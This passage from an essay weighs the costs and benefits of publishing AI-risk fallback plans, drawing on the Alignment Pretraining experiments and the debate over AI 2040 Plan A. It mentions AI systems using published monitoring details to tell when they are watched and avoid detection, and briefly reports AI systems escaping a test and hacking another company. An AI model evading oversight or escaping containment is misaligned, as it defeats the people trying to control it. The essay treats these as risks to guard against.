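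Kerckhoffs still allowed for some secrecy, but he advised keeping the secret small and easy to change. A company could publish that it makes surprise inspections of its AI systems and keep only the dates and the exact tests secret. If the dates leaked, it could choose new ones.

### AI systems as readers

Companies train AI systems on text from the internet, which may include the companies' own fallback plans. Text about AI systems that seize power might make new systems more likely to act that way, and a misaligned system might use what it learned to avoid detection.

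Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary internet text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two others on the ordinary text plus millions of invented papers, news reports and stories, which made up about 1% of the training. The AI systems in these documents behaved badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

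The researchers then asked each model whether an AI assistant would take an aligned or a misaligned action in each of 4,174 situations. They had written the extra documents to match about two thirds of these situations and held back the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read about AI | Situations that matched the extra documents | Other situations |
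|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI made the models' choices worse. Adding extra accounts of bad behaviour made them only slightly worse, and had no further effect in the unmatched situations. Adding extra accounts of good behaviour improved the choices far more than removing discussion of AI did.

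Tice and colleagues gave their models further training, as companies do before release. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one previously trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one previously trained only on ordinary text. The model trained on extra accounts of bad behaviour did slightly better than the ordinary one. Bad examples did have a lasting effect in some other versions of the experiment, which introduced them at different points in training.

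These models were far weaker than current systems, and choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting in the world. The researchers also could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Even so, the experiment gives authors little reason to worry that one gloomy plan will corrupt future AI, because the extra documents contained about as much text as 200,000 plans of 20,000 words each.

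A fallback plan can also describe the danger openly and still set a good example. Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A plan could similarly explain how an AI might be tempted to deceive its developers and why a trustworthy one would refuse.

The second risk is harder to dismiss, because one copy of a document may be enough to give an AI system useful information. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when they are watching. They suggest removing some especially harmful material from training data, but an AI agent that can search the web could still find the plan while doing another task. Authors should therefore keep the details of monitoring off the public internet rather than rely on companies to filter them out of training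 data.

### Publishing in stages

A group can publish part of a plan and restrict the rest. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviews how biologists, nuclear scientists and computer security researchers handle dangerous information, and applies the lessons to AI companies. A company can choose what to share, when to share it, and whether to share it with everyone, screened applicants or a few trusted researchers.

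A company can publish a secret later, but it can't take back something it has published, so it has reason to be cautious when it is unsure whether to publish. However, waiting also does harm that nobody can undo, because if a company reveals its fallback only when it needs it, outsiders will have no time to find the faults.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that a board from a company's safety and security teams review dangerous findings before publication. They also recommend storing restricted findings in private archives that record the date of each entry. A company could store the restricted part of its fallback plan the same way, so that an auditor could later check whether the company had rewritten the plan under pressure.

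For a fallback plan, the division might look like this:

| Kind of information | Publish | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | The aims, the estimated risk, the conditions for using the plan and the response to a rival's breach | The worst terms the authors would accept and the date on which they would give up |
| Capabilities | An evaluator's confirmation that the company is keeping to agreed limits | The exact size of its lead |
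| Weak points | Problems that need a new law or public money | Details that an attacker could use before anyone fixed them |
| Techniques | Safety methods that rivals could adopt | Details that would help an AI system avoid monitoring or a criminal get around safeguards |

Officials may need some of the restricted information to prepare, such as which data centre to protect or how many weeks they would have to respond. They can get it in private briefings. Companies that have promised to announce when they loosen their safeguards because of a reckless rival would still have to make that announcement publicly.

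Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar approach in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. Their joint statement of 5 December acknowledged the discoveries and supported the government's call to switch quickly to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

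Anthropic had been much more open about HAWK in July, when its findings did not affect any system in use. In December, full details might have helped attackers before organisations had time to switch. The public needed to know only that there was a problem and what to do about it.

But partial disclosure caused confusion. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay write in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Agencies and companies that plan to reveal only part of a fallback should agree on the wording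 beforehand, since outsiders can't consult the withheld details to settle a contradiction.

Even a brief acknowledgement helps attackers, who now know that there are weaknesses to look for and that AI can find them. The companies could accept this risk because a replacement for the vulnerable cryptography already existed. People writing a fallback plan may find a weak point that nobody knows how to repair. Announcing it would help attackers more than defenders, but the planners could still show it to a few independent experts who might find a repair.

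## What is gained by planning in the open, and when is it worth the costs?

A few trusted experts can review a plan without making its weak points public, but a published plan reaches people with different knowledge and motives. Private reviewers had already criticised drafts of *AI 2040: Plan A* when the AI Futures Project released it in July 2026, so we can roughly compare what they found with what the public added.

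The Plan A case can show how outsiders find faults in a detailed plan, how they misread it and how the group behind it responds. It can't show whether publishing a fallback weakens the main plan, because Plan A is itself a main plan, and publishing a detailed case for an international agreement wouldn't make people lose interest in one. The group also released a fallback roadmap for companies as a supplement, but Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* did not include it among the five points he expected people to discuss most.

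### Writing a plan out as a story

The AI Futures Project calls its method scenario scrutiny. It assumes that a government adopts a policy, then describes what would happen year by year, in enough detail to expose problems that a summary would hide. *AI 2040* assumes that the US government makes the choices the project recommends, and predicts the consequences. Other countries behave as the project expects they really would, and obstruct the United States when that suits them. Readers can dispute these predictions.

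For example, someone reading a proposal to inspect every country's AI chips can point out that it must also account for the chips inspectors miss. Astral Codex Ten reports the proposal's estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5%. This gave the plan a deadline, since the agreement has to achieve its purpose before a secret project can overtake it.

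The AI Futures Project thinks people rarely test their own proposals this way because they might find something embarrassing. Testing a rival's proposal takes a lot of work and rarely helps win an argument. The group expected criticism, so it asked readers to compare Plan A with other existing plans rather than with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices.

Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and hold war games, in which someone tries to defeat the plan. In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he described Japan's preparations for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one rehearsal, the officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they believed the Americans would not know they were coming, but the Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. The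 navy had found the fault in private, but nobody outside it could press the commanders to fix it. However, the plan relied on surprise, so it could not have been published.

Publication also led to misunderstanding. Many readers struggled to tell which parts of the story were aims and which were there for realism. The authors also felt they had to answer Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* welcomed criticism from several other people but said that Krier's "seriously mischaracterizes our proposal". Writing such replies takes time that could be spent improving the plan.

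### A criticism of the pause

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, found a more serious problem. Under the deal, governments hold back AI software from about 2030, but companies keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then fills its streets with wooden buildings. If the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster, would have much more computing power to draw on.

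Davidson took his figures from the authors' own supplements. Computing power grows about fivefold each year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. Growth then slows, but computing power increases roughly 100-fold again by 2040. Davidson used the authors' estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than in 2030. By 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

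The danger comes from research as well as hardware. Companies would have to publish their research, including techniques that governments then banned, and a country that broke the deal could immediately start using all those techniques. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, so each would have more rivals to fear.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a failed deal could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

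A reader who replied to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong doubted the larger figure because more chips can't speed up some research steps, such as an experiment that takes a week to give a result. To fit a year's progress into a day, AI systems would have to find a way around almost every such delay at once. This is a good objection to the figure for 2040 but a weaker one to the figure for 2033. Even an explosion that lasted two months would leave governments little time to respond.

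### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The plan already included a safeguard against this problem, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending encrypted permission messages. If either country cheated, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the data centres. Kokotajlo explained in his 80,000 Hours interview, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that the aim is to return everyone to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

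Davidson doubts that governments would detect cheating in time. A delay of several days might be too long, and a country could copy its AI models elsewhere before it lost the data centres. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for gaps in the inspections. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* expects AI to help enforce the deal, especially once lie detectors work well, but concedes that these tools will be weak when the deal begins.

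Destroying the data centres quickly could also be hard. The country that cheated might fly in troops to defend them or secretly disable the shutdown switches. If more than two powers were involved, a country might have to rely on a rival to destroy a data centre it could not reach itself.

Davidson's greatest concern is that a government would choose not to punish a cheat, because its own data centres would be destroyed in return. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here stop them from punishing cheats. By his figures, after such an exchange China would go from about half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much, because the United States would have more old chips in storage. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical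 economy.

He suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy.

Davidson's main alternative is to reverse the plan's priorities, so that governments stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. Less computing power would build up, but large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to check than smaller, more efficient ones that reason in a form people can't read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than data centres do. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start by letting software improve, because governments could add hardware later. If they let hardware grow first and changed their minds, they would have to destroy very valuable data centres.

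One commenter on Forethought's site thought this alternative was worse. Software progress is less predictable, since someone might discover a much more efficient way for AI to learn. It is also harder to regulate than large data centres, and the two governments would have to agree on which research to allow.

### How the authors responded

The day after the release, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* invited others to write a version that met Davidson's objection by limiting computing power, and noted that such a version might also be easier to enforce. In the public comments on the announcement, an author called a similar version one of about five plans that could compete with the published one. But the AI Futures Project still preferred progress through computing power, provided governments could destroy the new data centres if the deal failed.

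Kokotajlo discussed the criticism with Lawfare on 3 August. He said that destroying data centres was a fail-safe, and that the plan could work without it but would be riskier. He argued that if the deal collapsed, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and built-in switches would give them a less warlike option. He expected governments to use the switches only as a last resort, since losing the data centres would crash the economy. In saying so, he partly conceded Davidson's point about hesitation.

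Kokotajlo also gave a lower estimate of the effect of computing power, guessing that ten times as much would make an explosion about three times faster. The July follow-up had estimated that a tenfold reduction would make it about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. The table applies each estimate to Davidson's growth figures, and assumes that an increase speeds up an explosion by the same factor that an equal reduction slows it down.

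| Effect of ten times more computing power | Speed-up in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | Time for a year-long explosion in 2033 | Time in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times faster (Kokotajlo, August) | 9 | 81 | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times faster (used by Davidson) | 25 | 625 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times faster (follow-up, July) | 36 | 1,296 | 10 days | 7 hours |

Doubling the estimate from three to six makes the explosion 16 times faster in 2040, because the difference compounds over four tenfold increases. If Kokotajlo's lower figure is right, a government that hesitated for three days in 2033 might still act in time. By 2040, the same delay would last for most of the explosion.

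### What did publication add?

Davidson mentions in a footnote that he raised the problem when he commented on a draft, so private review had already found one of the plan's most important weaknesses. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the feedback that had mattered most was that the United States should regulate AI at home before seeking a deal with China. Private review may have raised this point too, because he linked it to a critique by Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the plan before its release.

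Publication let other people examine the dispute. Readers challenged both Davidson's arithmetic and his alternative, and Lawfare's host put the problem to Kokotajlo in front of an audience interested in law and policy. We can't tell whether this led him to lower his estimate. The group's offer to consider limits on computing power came too soon after publication for public debate to have influenced it much.

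Other readers raised new points. One noticed that the story relied on AI systems being good at philosophy but didn't explain how they would become good at it. An author agreed that this was a serious concern and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. He said the fullest discussion was in the roadmap for a company with a short lead, so the criticism applies directly to the fallback. A podcast host reported that Romeo Dean, another author, had conceded that publishing research would not slow software progress enough by itself, and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

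The authors also pointed out weaknesses in the plan themselves. They wrote a supplement on how the deal might decline, and their follow-up asked for more serious research on how often comparable agreements fail. As precedents, Astral Codex Ten cites the START and New START treaties, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Kokotajlo describes Plan A as "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks every alternative is worse.

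These admissions matter to anyone writing a fallback, because most fallbacks for AI risk assume there will never be a treaty. If a treaty collapsed after ten years, a company might have thousands of times more computing power and only days to use its lead. A roadmap that relies on pausing for several months would need a different version for that situation.

### Being ready when politics changes

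In the introduction to Plan A, Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. Mowshowitz gives COVID-19 as an example. In January 2020, few people would have believed that governments would soon close most workplaces and hand out trillions of dollars. He thinks more planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable, even though most people dismissed the idea at the time.

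Attitudes to AI also shifted within weeks of Plan A's release. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. After OpenAI's systems escaped from a test and hacked another company, he raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. These are small changes in one person's forecasts, but they show that a plan's prospects can improve within weeks.

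To be ready, governments and companies need tools as well as a written plan. Alexander writes that the equipment for checking what other countries' data centres are doing would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers and funders can start this work before any government signs a treaty, but only if they know what the treaty would need. Much of a company's fallback plan also depends on tools that outsiders could help build, such as better ways to monitor AI systems.

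Friedman's point is also a warning to people who publish fallbacks, because officials in a crisis may adopt whichever plan is most complete. If a company has a detailed fallback and nobody has worked out the details of the treaty, officials could choose the fallback simply because work on it can start immediately. Campaigners who want a treaty therefore need to prepare it at least as thoroughly as the fallback.

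### Putting pressure on organisations without a plan

A detailed public plan also makes it easier to ask other organisations for theirs. In one online exchange, a critic urged Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, to say openly that the company had no plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah said that in his experience detailed plans suited moderate projects, of up to about ten person-years of research, but not large and complex ones. The critic offered to bet at ten to one that programmes on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project listed the main technical problems early on, along with some plausible solutions to try.

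Shah replied that the company did have a plan by this standard, in a paper of more than 100 pages that he had already linked to. He added that people in AI safety rarely used the word "plan" that way. The critic had not read the paper and was relying on an AI-written summary, which suggested that the paper did not focus on superintelligence.

The pressure led to a clearer answer but no new plan, and the two still disagreed about whether the paper dealt with the hardest problem. Because the paper was public, other people could check for themselves instead of having to take Shah's word for it.

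Plan A asked for scenarios about an indefinite halt, limits on chips and a single international project, as well as less desirable plans that might be easier to carry out. It has prompted few detailed alternatives so far. Some critics reject this kind of planning altogether. According to Mowshowitz, Krier thinks the best strategy is to muddle through. Organisations that hold this view may feel little pressure from someone else's plan.

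### Letting assessors inside

A company can also open its plans and research to outside assessors without publishing everything. METR tried a limited version of this for a report on the risk of losing control of AI, and one of its staff described the difficulties in July 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI. METR sent questions to several companies but had to justify each one in advance, so its researchers had little chance to discover problems they had not already thought of. The staff member's friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

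Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could remove information from the report. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the material. One employee who tested a company's systems from the inside had to hide how it was going from his manager for three weeks. When METR could talk to more people, they raised many points that the small group had missed. This is good evidence that a wider readership helps, since the same material went first to a few reviewers and then to more.

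The METR writer still thinks outside auditing can achieve a great deal, and is especially keen on embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company. These assessors could check whether the company had the staff, computing power and tools its fallback plan needed. They could also tell the public whether the company was meeting its own conditions for a pause, without revealing the size of its lead. But they would see only what the company agreed to show them, and a small team could share the company's blind spots. The writer would prefer all AI research to be public, but accepts that this would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of the US lead over China.

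### A break-even calculation

The benefits of publication mostly make the fallback better, while the most serious cost is damage to the main plan. Let *P* be the chance that the main plan succeeds, and *s* the chance that the fallback prevents a catastrophe if the main plan fails. A catastrophe then happens only if both fail, which has a probability of

(1 − *P*) × (1 − *s*)

Suppose publication changes these chances from *P*₀ and *s*₀ to *P*₁ and *s*₁. It reduces the risk if (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *s*₁) is less than (1 − *P*₀)(1 − *s*₀). Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of success that the main plan can have before publication does more harm than good:

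*P*₁ > 1 − (1 − *P*₀)(1 − *s*₀)/(1 − *s*₁)

For example, suppose the main plan has a 30% chance of success and criticism raises the fallback's chance from 20% to 35%. The break-even point for the main plan is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8/0.65, or about 14%, so publishing is worthwhile even if it halves the main plan's chance. If the main plan starts at 80%, the break-even point is about 75%, because the fallback matters less when people will probably never need it.

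The table also includes a case where criticism improves the fallback by only five percentage points. All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much publication changes either chance.

| Main plan's chance before publication | Break-even if the fallback improves from 20% to 35% | Break-even if it improves from 20% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No minimum | 4% |
| 20% | 2% | 15% |
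| 30% | 14% | 25% |
| 50% | 38% | 47% |
| 80% | 75% | 79% |

With the larger improvement, publication is worthwhile however much it harms the main plan, provided that plan's initial chance of success is below about 19%. Most of the AI Futures Project's 5–20% range for its own proposal is below this level. The formula also assumes that a successful main plan removes all the danger. If a 15% risk of catastrophe remains, as Kokotajlo estimates for Plan A, the break-even points in the two examples fall from 14% to 9% and from 75% to 74%.

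However, full publication should be compared with private review and partial publication as well as with silence. The next table assumes that private reviewers find about half of what the public would find and leak nothing. It also assumes that partial publication attracts most of the useful criticism but withholds the details that would most help rivals or alarm officials. The last two columns give the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

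| Option | Fallback's chance | Share of the main plan's chance lost | Main plan starts at 30% | Main plan starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 20% | None | 44.0% | 84.0% |
| Private review | 28% | None | 49.6% | 85.6% |
| Partial publication | 33% | 5% | 52.1% | 83.9% |
| Full publication | 35% | 15% | 51.6% | 79.2% |

On these assumptions, partial publication is best when the main plan will probably fail, and private review is best when it will probably succeed. But partial and full publication are so close in the 30% column that a small change in the assumptions would reverse their order. If full publication also took away only 5% of the main plan's chance of success, it would do best there, at 53.5%. Private review would still be best in the 80% column.

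Publication is also harder to justify when compared with private review. If reviewers have already raised the fallback's chance of success to 28%, full publication adds only seven percentage points. For publication to be worthwhile, a main plan that starts at 30% must then stay above about 22%, rather than 14%. Davidson's early comments on Plan A suggest that good reviewers can find some of the largest faults, so authors should not credit publication with every improvement that criticism brings.

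Some effects of publication could change the inputs considerably. The climate experiments suggest that a frank description of a risky fallback would reduce public support only slightly and might even increase it, which favours publication. But *s* would fall if a rival exploited a weak point or a company quoted the fallback without following it, and publication would then harm both plans.

Authors can learn something about these effects before deciding whether to publish. They can start with private review, correct the worst faults and ask a few officials how they would interpret the plan. They should also consider whether anyone would bother to criticise it. The AI Futures Project already had a large audience from its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. A less famous group might publish a long fallback plan and receive hardly any useful comments, but a journalist or lobbyist might still find the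 one sentence that made a treaty look hopeless. Such a group could pay experts to look for faults. Even the AI Futures Project was considering cash prizes for useful work on its plan.
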